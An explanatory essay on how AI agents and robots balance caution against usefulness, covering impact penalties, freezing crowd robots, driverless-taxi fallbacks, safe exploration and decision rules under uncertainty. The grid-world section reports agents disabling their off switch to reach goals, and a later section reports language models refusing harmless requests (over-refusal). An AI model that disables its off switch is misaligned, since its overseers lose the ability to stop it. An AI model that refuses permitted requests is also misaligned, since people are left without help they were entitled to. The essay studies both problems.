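In tests on five small grid worlds with λ at 0.67, an agent using the method got the best possible result in all five, while an ordinary agent did so in two. The agent using the method avoided pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person on the way to its goal. In one world, it could reach its goal only by disabling its off switch, so the best result was to fail at the task.

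If λ is above 1, the agent never reaches a goal that ends the episode. It can collect no auxiliary reward after the episode ends, so the penalty equals the sum it is divided by, and the ratio is 1. Reaching a goal worth 1 then earns 1 − λ, which is negative.

The penalty for disabling the off switch was too small in a version that learned without a model of its environment and looked only one step ahead. Suppose an auxiliary reward pays 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. That reward is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it waits one step first, so the penalty for disabling it now is tiny. This version left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, a setting that also kept it from reaching its goals in the other worlds. The agent that passed all five tests had a perfect model and looked nine steps ahead, so it could compare staying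 on with being off.

A badly chosen comparison can even make an agent undo something good. Some agents compare the world with what it would have been if they had never acted. In one test, a conveyor belt carried a vase towards the edge of the grid, where it would break. These agents rescued the vase, collected the reward, and then put it back on the belt to make the world match the one in which they had never acted. Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

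The decision rule favours inaction on the assumption that doing nothing is a harmless fallback. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a large λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. This is a reasonable defence if the agent becomes useful before it becomes harmful. It did in their crate test, where side effects returned only at small values of λ, but results from five grid worlds can't establish that it always will.

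### The robot that could not cross a cafeteria

A robot may also stand still or make unnecessary manoeuvres when its surroundings become so complex that its planner rates every way forward as unsafe. Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*.

Small risks add up quickly in a crowd. Suppose a route carries an independent 2% risk of collision with each person near it, and the robot rejects any route with a total risk above 10%. With five people, the total is 9.6% and the robot takes the route. A sixth person raises it to 11.4%, so the robot stays where it is, although people walk through such crowds every day.

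Uncertainty about where people will go makes the problem worse, because it grows with every step the robot looks ahead. Suppose the standard deviation of a person's predicted position is 0.3 metres after one second and the variance grows at a constant rate. After nine seconds the standard deviation is 0.9 metres. A circle with a radius of two standard deviations is then 3.6 metres across, and a few such circles can cover every path through a room.

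Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that the robot would still freeze even with perfect predictions of where each person was about to walk. When people approach shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap, so the robot has to go all the way round them. In reality they would move apart to let it through. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) also attributes freezing to both growing uncertainty and the lack of a model of cooperation.

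Trautman and Krause's remedy is to predict the robot's path and everyone else's together. They start with a separate prediction for each person and for the robot, multiply the probabilities, and then multiply the result by

1 − α × e^(−d/2h²)

for every pair at every moment. Here d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the model rules out close encounters. With α at 0.99, h at 0.5 and distances in metres, a moment at which two paths come within 10 centimetres multiplies the probability by 0.19, while a distance of 2 metres multiplies it by 0.98. The most probable combination is therefore one in which people and robot all give way a little. The robot takes the first step of its own path in that combination, looks again and recalculates.

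In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the idea in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. At lunchtime, with 5 to 30 people around, a robot had to travel 6 metres through a 20-square-metre area. People had overlooked an earlier, smaller version of the robot, so the researchers built this one up to roughly the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat. Overhead cameras tracked the crowd, and each planner received the positions of the five people most likely to collide with the robot.

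An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was doing anything effective to avoid a collision. The researchers counted such runs as unsafe:

| What the planner assumed about people | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| They ignore the robot | 126 | 63% |
| They cooperate, and each has one known destination | 89 | 28% |
| They cooperate, and each has several possible destinations | 108 | 19% |

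The planner that predicted no cooperation from people was too cautious about the middle of the room. To keep the robot away from people, it often chose a route along the walls, which was more dangerous because the robot couldn't steer accurately enough to follow them safely.

A simpler planner drove straight ahead at the highest speed it judged safe. By design, it had no unsafe runs, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped moving forward and waited for the crowd to thin. Trautman and colleagues add that people find a stationary robot hard to read, because it might be waiting for them or switched off. Their cooperative robot turned on the spot while it looked for a way through, which showed people that it was trying to move. At most crowd densities, it was nearly as fast as a robot that a person controlled remotely.

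The experiment supports the case for modelling cooperation, with some reservations. The operator stayed within a few metres of the robot and probably influenced the crowd. The team completed 488 of about 800 attempted runs, including those by the simpler planner and by human drivers. Every autonomous planner that kept moving consistently failed at densities above 0.8 people per square metre. A rate of one unsafe run in five is also far too high for a robot with no operator beside it.

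The main fault was the assumption that people would ignore the robot. That assumption and a strict limit on risk together brought the robot to a standstill. Designers of cautious planners can answer that some people, such as someone reading a phone, won't notice the robot, and that it may hit them if it relies on them to move. *Frozone* (2020) therefore tries to reduce freezing without assuming cooperation. Its planner predicts where pedestrians are likely to block the robot and steers it away from that area early. It is meant for crowds of up to one person per square metre, because in denser crowds a robot can hardly avoid freezing without people's help.

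### When the fallback does the damage

In all these cases, the fallback at least seemed harmless. Two incidents in San Francisco show what can happen when it isn't.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over while she was underneath. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles order that suspended Cruise's permits later that month, the taxi moved about 20 feet and reached 7 miles per hour before it stopped again, with the woman still under it.

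Pulling over was one of the car's fallbacks. In a recall filing that November, Cruise told the federal road safety regulator that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and so ordered the car to pull out of traffic when it should have stayed still. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise's lawyers, found that one of the car's cameras had shown the woman's legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but didn't identify or track them as part of a person.

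The taxi failed partly because it misidentified the kind of collision, and partly because its fallback was to pull over, which is safe only if nobody is under the car. Suppose that waiting in the lane has an expected harm of 1, from the delay and the risk that another car hits the taxi, and that dragging a person has a harm of 1,000. Moving is then justified only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 1,000. After an impact with a pedestrian, a car that has lost track of her can't put the chance that low. Acting only on the most likely kind of collision repeats the mistake of the minimum description length robot on the painted floor.

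Cruise used the manoeuvre because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. The city's fire department had complained for months about driverless cars getting in its way. Cruise estimated that, without a change to the software, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. An event that rare would be easy to miss in testing. The recall covered 950 cars, and the new software kept them stationary after a collision like this one.

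Two years later, driverless taxis caused trouble by staying put. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's taxis stopped at junctions and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service that evening.

In a statement a few days later, Waymo said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm before they proceed. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that the requests piled up and the cars stood waiting for answers.

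Suppose ten people each answer two requests a minute, and the cars send 40 a minute. The staff can handle only 20, so the queue grows by 20 every minute, and after half an hour a new request waits 30 minutes. The same staff could be idle most of the time on an ordinary day. The theorems about agents that ask a mentor don't cover this case. They assume that the mentor answers immediately, and they limit how often one agent asks over its lifetime, whereas a fleet needs a limit on how many cars ask at the same time.

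By Waymo's account, the cars had the right rule for unlit traffic lights, so the fault was in a fallback check that depended on a prompt answer. Waymo defended the checks as a precaution it had introduced when it had far fewer cars. It said it would tell the cars about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and improve its emergency plans.

### Refusing harmless requests

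A language model's usual fallback is to refuse. Researchers call it over-refusal when the model refuses a request it could safely have answered, and they measure it by counting how many harmless requests the model turns down. The test also needs dangerous requests, because a model could get a perfect score on harmless requests alone by answering everything, or on dangerous requests alone by refusing everything.

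XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, has 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 dangerous prompts for comparison. One harmless prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Meta's Llama 2, released that year, refused 38% of the harmless prompts outright with its standard instructions. OR-Bench, a 2024 test with about 80,000 prompts, found that models which refused more of the dangerous requests generally refused more of the harmless ones too.

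Those models are now old, and developers report far lower rates on their own tests. In May 2025 Anthropic put the rate for Claude Opus 4 at 0.07% of harmless requests. In February 2026 it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of any recent Claude model. These figures aren't comparable with the 38% for Llama 2, because XSTest uses prompts written to trigger mistakes. Even if the overall rate is 0.07%, it could be much higher for nurses or security researchers, whose ordinary work sounds dangerous more often.

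Most of a model's refusals can be mistakes even if it rarely refuses harmless requests. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, and the model refuses 95% of the dangerous requests and 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 requests it refuses 95 dangerous ones and 999 harmless ones, so about 91% of its refusals are mistakes.

An overcautious refusal can come from a fault in any part of the model's decision. When a model refuses to explain how to "kill" a computer program, it wrongly believes the request is harmful, probably because it learned in training to use the word as a shortcut for recognising harm. If it recognises that a request is almost certainly harmless and still refuses, its decision rule may be too strict, or it may have a habit of inaction, like the omission bias in its advice on moral dilemmas.

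Designers may also have assumed that refusing does no harm. If a useful answer scores 1, a harmful one scores −100 and a refusal scores 0, the model should refuse whenever the chance of harm is above about 1%, the same limit as for the robot on the painted floor. But if someone urgently needs to know whether two medicines are safe together, a refusal might score −5. The model should then answer unless the chance of harm is above about 6%.

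Developers defend a strict policy by arguing that nobody can take back a dangerous answer, while a person who is refused can rephrase a harmless question. This argument is stronger for questions about weapons than for questions about medicines, because someone refused an answer about medicines may give up or guess. In August 2025 OpenAI described a way of training models to be as helpful as possible within safety limits, which lets them give a partial answer and explain what they left out. A person who asks about two medicines could then at least learn which symptoms need a doctor.

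## How can an agent stay cautious and still learn new actions?

A robot that always goes around paint never finds out whether its caution is justified. It could get the missing evidence from a person who already knows, from small accidents it survives, or from practice in a simulator, but each source works only under certain conditions.

### Asking for help

The idealised agents of Cohen and Hutter and of Ebtekar and Cohen hand decisions to a mentor, but they weigh too many hypotheses for any computer to run them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) presents an agent that relies instead on a measure of how similar two situations are.

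A catastrophe here is any harm that nobody can repair. At each step, the agent either acts or asks the mentor to choose the action. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities over the actions taken is the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run. The agent never sees the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run minus its own. In a long enough run, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks should be close to zero.

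The agent can stop asking only if one answer is useful in more than one situation. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume what they call local generalisation:

| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Here μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, m(x) is the action the mentor takes in x, and L is a constant. Suppose the mentor drove through a doorway 100 centimetres wide, and L is 0.001 per centimetre. If the robot repeats that action at a doorway 98 centimetres wide, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most 0.002 lower than if it had done what the mentor would do there.

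This assumption is not enough. Suppose situations lie along a line with 10,000 sections, and in each section one of two actions is perfectly safe while the other carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The agent can't use an answer in one section to learn about the others. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 questions must guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. Its chance of getting through the run is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor's is 100%. The agent could cover every section with 10,000 questions, but Plaut and colleagues prove that with finer divisions, any agent fails if the share of its steps spent asking questions approaches zero.

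They avoid this by also assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited flexibility, such as "drive through any doorway wider than some fixed width". The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy in the class. At occasional random times, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of the candidates that would have chosen differently. Otherwise, it draws a candidate according to the weights and looks at the action that candidate would choose. It takes that action if it has a record of the mentor doing the same in a similar enough situation, and asks the mentor if it doesn't.

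The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the damage each one does. If the robot accepts only examples within 2 centimetres of the doorway in front of it, ten mistakes reduce its chance of getting through the run by at most 2 percentage points.

For a run of T steps, with situations described by n numbers, the guarantees grow or shrink as

regret: T^(−1/(2n+1))  questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

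apart from constants and logarithms. With a million steps and one number, these come to 0.01 and 100,000. With ten numbers they come to about 0.52 and 720,000, so the agent might ask on most steps and still be much less safe than its mentor. The agent needs so many answers because examples have to cover the whole space of situations, which grows very quickly with each added number.

### Earning reward where mistakes are permanent

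An agent that only avoids catastrophe may not get much done. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the method to agents that must also earn reward. It illustrates the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, where one untried action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent on its own can only guess, but a mentor can show it which action to take.

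Earlier guarantees often compared the agent with its mentor from whatever situation the agent had reached. A robot at the bottom of a pit would pass that test, because nobody could do better from there. Plaut and colleagues instead compare separate runs by the agent and the mentor from the same starting point, so falling into the pit counts against the robot. They prove that the agent's total shortfall in reward and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the number of steps, even if nobody ever resets the agent.

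When situations are complicated, both totals grow only slightly more slowly than the number of steps. With ten numbers describing each situation and a million steps, the formula gives about 530,000 for each total, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it must measure the distance between situations perfectly.

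That requirement matters on the painted floor. If the robot describes a floor by its slope and texture, paint looks almost identical to bare floor, and the robot will cross without asking. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case with X-rays, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot would normally carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, they argue, a good description would treat the two spots as dissimilar. But the distance measure can reflect the jump only after someone knows about it or the agent learns it.

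### When nobody can answer

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies the problem without a mentor. The agent can either abstain, which always gives a reward of 0, or follow an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The policy works well in one familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that situation.

The agent always abstains outside a trusted region around the familiar situation. It divides the region into small boxes and follows the policy in each box until the results show that doing so is harmful. For a run of T steps, the region has a radius of ln T, which is about 14 for a million steps. If L is 1, a mistake inside the region therefore causes a loss of at most about 14.

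Liaw and Plaut prove that the agent's average regret falls to zero if situations keep coming from the same source. They also prove that an agent that always acts on the first step, however strange the situation, can have infinite expected regret. But if every situation is far from the familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee good results, because the agent has nowhere safe to experiment.

This agent learns by making mistakes it can recover from. If a painted patch fell inside the trusted region, the robot would drive onto it to find out what happens. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no loss in their model is strictly permanent, since a long enough run can make up for any loss. But a robot that has broken its axle can't continue the run to make up for the damage.

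Abstaining can be useful even without such a theorem. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) reports that language-model agents became much safer, and only slightly less helpful, when they had explicit permission to quit risky tasks. The result comes from one benchmark, ToolEmu. An agent that asked a clarifying question instead of quitting might have finished some of the tasks.

### Adjusting caution after harm

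An agent can also turn its caution up after something goes wrong and down when nothing does. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, analyse a rule of this kind. They use a setting that measures aggressiveness, and reversing its sign gives a caution setting c:

new c = c + step size × (observed loss − target rate)

The loss is between 0 and 1. Suppose the target is 0.05, the step size is 0.1, and a harm counts as a loss of 1. One harm then raises c by 0.095, and each harmless step lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless steps cancel one harm. c therefore stays roughly level only if one step in 20 is harmful, which is the target rate.

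Adding up all the changes to c over t steps gives

average loss = target + (final c − starting c) / (step size × t)

The average can therefore stay well above the target only if c keeps rising. Lekeufack and colleagues assume that this can't happen, because at some safe level of caution the average loss over any K steps is no higher than the target. The average loss after t steps is then at most

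target + [ (safe level − starting c) / step size + K ] / t

If c starts at 0, the safe level is 1, and K is 5, then the extra term is 15/t. After 1,000 steps, the limit is 6.5%, or 65 harms. The guarantee holds without a model of the world, even if an opponent chooses what happens.

However, the rule responds to a harm only after it has happened. In this example, the limit is above 100% for the first 15 steps, so it guarantees nothing about them. Lowering the target to zero wouldn't solve the problem, because the formula would still allow 15 harms in total. If the robot falls into a pit and can't continue, adjusting its setting afterward won't help.

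A long safe record also makes the robot bolder. A thousand uneventful crossings of bare floor lower c by 5, and raising it back would take 53 harms. The robot could therefore be at its least cautious when it reaches its first painted patch. Designers can set a minimum for c without weakening the limit on average loss, but they would have to know how much caution the paint requires.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated robot crossing a busy area, using pedestrians recorded in a drone video. The setting controlled how strongly the robot avoided people, and the goal was an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person. The step sizes are in different units from those in the example above.

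| Planner | Time to cross | Closest approach | Collision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Fixed, very cautious | Never arrived | 2.27 m | No |
| Avoids every position where a person might be (three settings) | 24.7 to 27.2 s | 0.08 to 0.80 m | Yes, in all three |
| Adjusts caution, step size 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | Yes |
| Adjusts caution, step sizes 100 to 1,000 | 16.2 to 17.4 s | 1.12 to 1.27 m | No |

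With a step size of 50, the robot adapted too slowly and hit someone, although its average distance was 3.3 metres. With a step size of 1,000, its average distance was 3.6 metres, but it still spent a tenth of the time within about 1.8 metres of a person. The test used one scene with recorded people who couldn't step aside, so it shows how the rule behaves but not how often it prevents collisions.

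An average suits their simulated assembly line better, because a dropped item does little harm and the next one arrives a moment later. The rule adjusted the speed of a conveyor belt while a robot arm picked up items, with a target of 5% failed grasps. Across 1,000 simulations, it kept failures within the target and performed as well as a controller that knew the right speed from the start.

### Practising before it matters

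When even one accident in deployment is too many, an agent can learn from accidents during training instead. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, trained agents in many simulated environments where crashes did no lasting harm, then moved them to an unfamiliar environment where a crash ended the attempt.

During practice, a group of neural networks learned to predict what each action would do and whether it would lead to a catastrophe. The practice environments differed in ways the agent couldn't observe directly, such as the width of the car it was driving, so the networks' predictions reflected that uncertainty. In the new environment, the agent scored each plan by

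predicted reward − λ × (sum, over the plan's steps, of the share of networks predicting a catastrophe)

Suppose there are five networks and a tight turn takes three steps. None of the networks predicts a crash on the first step, one does on the second, and two do on the third, so the fractions predicting a crash add up to 0.6. If the turn is worth 10 and λ is 20, its score is 10 − 20 × 0.6 = −2, and the agent prefers a wide turn worth 5 for which no network predicts a crash. The agent keeps training the networks on what happens, so it can become less cautious as their predictions improve.

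In the driving task, the practice cars were 0.05 to 0.1 units wide, and the car in the hardest test was 0.2 units wide. Only the agent that penalised predicted catastrophes completed the turn in that test. It drove slowly and swung wide, while the other agents hit the edge of the road on nearly every attempt. In another task, a simulated running figure had a disabled front foot. The cautious agent earned about 1,400 points, compared with nearly 1,200 for an agent that had the same practice but no penalty. When the task was to rotate two balls in a robot hand, the cautious agent dropped them less often than the unpenalised agent at all six sizes tested.

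The results were much worse when the agent had to balance a pole on a cart. It had practised with poles 0.4 to 0.8 units long, and when the test pole was 1.5 or longer, nearly every method failed on almost every attempt. Caution earned more reward by delaying the fall, but didn't prevent it. The cautious agent also did slightly worse than others in driving and pole balancing when the test resembled practice. A second version, which judged each plan by the worst half of its predicted rewards, scored only 750 with the running figure, so pessimism about reward was a poor substitute for predicting harm directly.

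These agents had ten attempts or more at each task, and could restart after a crash. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) aim for safety during every attempt. Their agent, SOOPER, begins with a cautious policy learned in a simulator or from recorded data. Before each new action, it makes a pessimistic estimate of the harm that would follow if it took the action and then returned to the cautious policy. It adds this estimate to the harm already done in that attempt. If the total is below a fixed limit, it takes the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over.

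With a budget of 10 and 4 already used, SOOPER would try an action that might use another 5 but not one that might use another 7. It estimates higher use when it is unsure what an action will do, so new actions become available as it learns. SOOPER does its bolder experiments inside its learned model of the world, where an attempt ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over. The agent then receives only a low estimate of the reward that policy would earn. Training therefore favours new behaviour that earns more without using up the budget.

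Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected harm stays within the budget in every attempt. They report that SOOPER was safer and performed better than earlier methods in simulation, and they also tested it on real hardware. But a limit on expected harm can still permit a rare disaster. If a fall counts as 100 units of harm and the budget is 1, each attempt may carry up to a 1% chance of a fall, ignoring discounting, and the chance of at least one fall grows with repeated attempts.

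The proof also requires the starting policy to be safe under every model the agent considers plausible. If that policy comes from a simulator, the designers must know how much the simulator could differ from reality. For example, if the simulator treats all floor as solid, its error at the painted patch is the full depth of the pit.

### Which source of evidence fits the danger?

The warehouse robot could ask a worker about the paint if she knows what lies under it and can answer before the robot has to move. Waymo's cars had to wait for staff during the San Francisco power cut, however competent the staff may have been. The robot must also recognise that paint is new to it, or it won't ask.

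An agent can adjust its caution after harm even if nobody knew about the danger beforehand. This would work well for finding out how fast the robot can drive past shelves of towels. The method only works if the robot can survive the harm and its sensors can detect it. If the robot scrapes people's ankles without registering the contact, it records those steps as harmless and becomes less cautious.

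A simulator can let the robot fall as many times as it needs to, but only in ways that somebody has built into it. Zhang and colleagues' driving agent handled a car twice as wide as any it had practised with, probably because the width had varied throughout its practice. If painted surfaces always hold the robot's weight in the simulator, the networks will all predict a safe crossing, and their agreement will make the robot confident. A worker who has seen the pit could correct the robot by answering one question.

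## When is a bias towards caution justified?

When no worker is there to answer, the robot has to choose between the paint and the detour using the probabilities it already has. If it maximizes expected value, it will be careful whenever a fall would do far more harm than a crossing would do good. An agent has a bias towards caution if it also refuses actions that have the highest expected value. People usually defend such a bias by arguing that some harm is permanent, or that nobody knows the probabilities.

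### The break-even rule

Let G be what the agent gains over the fallback if an action goes well, L what it loses if the action does harm, and p the probability of harm. Acting is worth (1 − p)G − pL and the fallback is worth 0, so the agent should act only if

p < G / (G + L)

If crossing the paint gains 1 and the possible loss is 100, the robot should cross only when the risk of that loss is below 1 in 101, or about 1%, so it stays off the paint at a 6% risk. If the parcel is urgent and crossing gains 10, the limit rises to 10 in 110, or about 9%, and the robot should cross.

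A footnote in Jeffrey (1956), *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, gives a more general form of the rule. For each hypothesis, the agent subtracts the value of the alternative from the value of acting, then multiplies the difference by the hypothesis's probability. It acts if the sum of these results is positive. Harm that would happen either way cancels out. If the pit also runs under the detour, the robot would fall on both routes, so that hypothesis gives it no reason to prefer the detour.

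The fallback can also do harm of its own. If its expected harm is F, the limit becomes

p < (G + F) / (G + L)

Suppose the detour runs down an aisle that forklifts use, with a 10% chance of a collision with a loss of 50. F is then 5, and with G back at 1 the limit is 6/101 (about 5.94%). The robot estimates a 1/17 chance of a fall (about 5.88%), so it should cross, because crossing is worth −4.94 and the detour −5. When F is as large as L, the limit reaches 100% and the agent should always act. The driverless taxi had a fallback of this kind when it pulled over with a woman underneath it.

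Regulators face the same problem. A National Academies volume argues that they should judge a safety measure by its net effect on risk. It suggests that the American ban on the sweetener cyclamate may have replaced a small risk with a larger one, because people turned to saccharin. The risks of both were very uncertain, so nobody could be sure whether the ban raised or lowered the net risk.

### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

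A robot that breaks in a pit can't learn from the fall and do better next time. The loss L should account for part of this. If the robot would have earned another 500 points during its working life, L should include those points as well as the loss of the robot itself. An additional penalty for permanence would then count those points twice.

An irreversible action can also prevent an agent from using what it learns later. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied this problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A developer can leave a wilderness alone now and build on it later, but can't restore it after building. If people may learn in the meantime how much the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone for now has an extra value, even if nobody dislikes risk. Economists call this quasi-option value, and a comparison between building now and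 never building leaves it out.

Suppose an irreversible act gains 10 or loses 8 with equal chance, and the agent can pay 1 to wait and find out which. Its options are worth

acting now: ½ × 10 − ½ × 8 = 1

waiting, then acting only if the news is good: ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 − 1 = 4

If the agent learns nothing by waiting, it loses 1 and then faces the same gamble, so waiting is worth 0 and the agent should act now.

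If the agent compares the act only with never acting, the break-even rule approves it in every version of this example, because the 50% risk is below the limit of 10/18, about 56%. The rule gives the right answer if the agent instead compares the act with "wait, then choose", which has a value of 4. The case for waiting therefore rests on ordinary expected value, applied to all the agent's options.

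Waiting for a worker's answer can be worthwhile even if the answer might be wrong. If it is right with probability r, waiting and following it is worth 9r − 5, which is better than acting at once when r is greater than 2/3.

Acting can be the better way to learn when the agent can undo the action. If it can back out after a bad result and lose only 1 instead of 8, acting now is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 1 = 4.5, slightly more than waiting. For example, a robot that doesn't know how fast it can take a corner with a load of towels should probably try it.

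Many choices fall between these cases because the agent can act by degrees. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value change when a developer can build on part of the land. A robot might likewise push an empty trolley onto the paint before following it. But some risks can't be taken by degrees. In Jeffrey's example, a skater on ice that might not hold can't choose to fall only partway in.

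An OECD chapter lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn as the conditions for quasi-option value. It adds that a policy's costs can be irreversible too, as when a company buys equipment with only one use. If the warehouse's owners would have to build a permanent bridge round the paint, they have a reason to delay that precaution until someone has looked under the paint.

### When nobody knows the probability

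The robot's estimate of 1/17 depended on the language used to measure description length, and another language gave 1/129. The designers may have no good reason to prefer either language.

Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, describe an agent that keeps a whole set C of probability distributions. It gives each action f the value

J(f) = the lowest value of E_P[ u(f) ] over all P in C

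Here u is utility, which measures how good an outcome is, and E_P is the average under the distribution P. The agent computes the average utility under each distribution in C and uses the lowest. If C contains every probability of a fall from 1/129 to 1/17, and the penalty for a fall is 100, the lowest average for crossing is −4.9, so the robot takes the detour.

This rule is much less pessimistic than Cohen and Hutter's design, which uses the worst world-model still under consideration, however improbable. With a penalty of 10, crossing averages at least +0.35 under every distribution in C, so Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent crosses. Cohen and Hutter's agent would detour if its threshold b were 0.95.

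Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from conditions on an agent's preferences. One condition, uncertainty aversion, is that when an agent considers two options equally good, it considers hedging between them at least as good as choosing either. Suppose exactly one of two painted patches is sound, and the robot has no idea which. Crossing the sound patch gains 1 and crossing the other loses 1. If C contains every possible probability, choosing either patch is worth −1 under the rule. Choosing by a fair coin toss is worth 0, because the robot has an even chance of gaining or losing 1 whichever patch is sound.

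A Bayesian can object that the robot doesn't stick to its own plan. Suppose it could also turn back, which is worth −0.5. Before the toss, it prefers to use the coin, which is worth 0. Once the left-hand patch has been selected, crossing it is again worth −1, so the robot turns back, even though it learned nothing about the floor from the toss. A Bayesian robot that gave each patch a probability of one half would value either crossing at 0 both before and after the toss.

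A Bayesian can also deal with the two languages by averaging over them. If the designers give each a weight of one half, the probability of a fall is about 3.3%, and crossing is worthwhile until the penalty passes 29, compared with 16 under the worst-case rule. The two rules therefore disagree only for penalties in that range. At a penalty of 100, the robot takes the detour under either rule, because the higher estimate makes up most of the average. An ordinary Bayesian who is uncertain about a small probability can therefore be fairly cautious too.

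The range of disagreement depends on how much weight the designers give each language, and they may find those weights as hard to justify as the original probability. *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, by Gilboa, Schmeidler and two colleagues, separates out the choices that don't depend on the weights. The paper calls it "objectively rational" to prefer one action to another if the first does at least as well under every distribution in the set. In the painted-floor example, crossing passes this test when the penalty is below 16, and the detour passes when it is above 128. Between those figures the evidence doesn't settle the question, and the worst-case rule favours the detour.

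Jeffrey objects that a worst-case rule makes an agent's beliefs depend on which outcomes are bad for it. He cites a proof by the statistician Abraham Wald that, under weak conditions, choosing by the worst case amounts to acting on the least favourable prior. That prior depends on the agent's task, so two robots would use different probabilities for the same floor. A delivery robot would act as if the chance of a pit were 1/17. An inspection robot deciding whether to dig up the paint, which wastes effort if there is no pit, would act as if the chance were 1/129.

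Wald had already considered this kind of objection in a 1950 book, and suggested that it may still be reasonable to act as though nature were an opponent, since nobody knows what nature has chosen. Jeffrey accepted that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but thought that nobody had explained when. One plausible case is when an agent faces a real opponent, such as a vandal who paints over pits to trap robots. Another is when an agent searches thousands of options for the highest estimate, because it tends to pick options whose danger it has underestimated.

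A person can also pay special attention to bad outcomes when she knows the odds. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* calls this risk-avoidance and distinguishes it from ambiguity-aversion, which responds to a lack of sharp probabilities. One risk-avoiding rule starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by the square of its probability. With a penalty of 10 for a fall, crossing is then worth

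−10 + (16/17)² × 11 ≈ −0.26

so the robot detours, although the expected value of crossing is +0.35.

That attitude may suit someone facing a single serious gamble, but it is hard to defend for small risks taken repeatedly. If the robot met 1,000 independent patches on those terms and could recover from every fall, crossing them all would gain about 350 points on average, with very little chance of an overall loss. Avoiding risk is easier to defend when a fall ends the run, because the robot can't make up the loss with later gains.

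### The precautionary principle

Governments have written this kind of caution into law. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the precautionary principle was partly a response to cases such as asbestos, where regulators ignored a danger because no one had proved that it caused disease. By the time there was proof, it was often too late to prevent severe harm.

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) compares several versions of the principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. The 1998 Wingspread Declaration goes further by calling for precautions against threatened harm and placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The break-even rule often recommends action against an unproven danger, so it is compatible with the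 Rio version.

Sunstein rejects the strong form of the precautionary principle because it gives no guidance. Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule that requires proof of safety forbids all of them. The robot might fall if it crosses, hit a forklift if it detours, or block a fire exit if it stops, and nobody can prove in advance that any of these options is safe.

He suggests that the principle appears to give guidance because people notice only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, for example, and often assume that nature is harmless until people interfere. Designers can make a similar mistake when they list the harms a robot could cause by moving but leave out those it could cause by standing still.

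Steel argues that a usable version of the precautionary principle must be proportional. A review of his *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* explains that each version combines a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. A consistent version must not recommend against its own precaution, and an efficient one must recommend cheaper precautions over more expensive ones.

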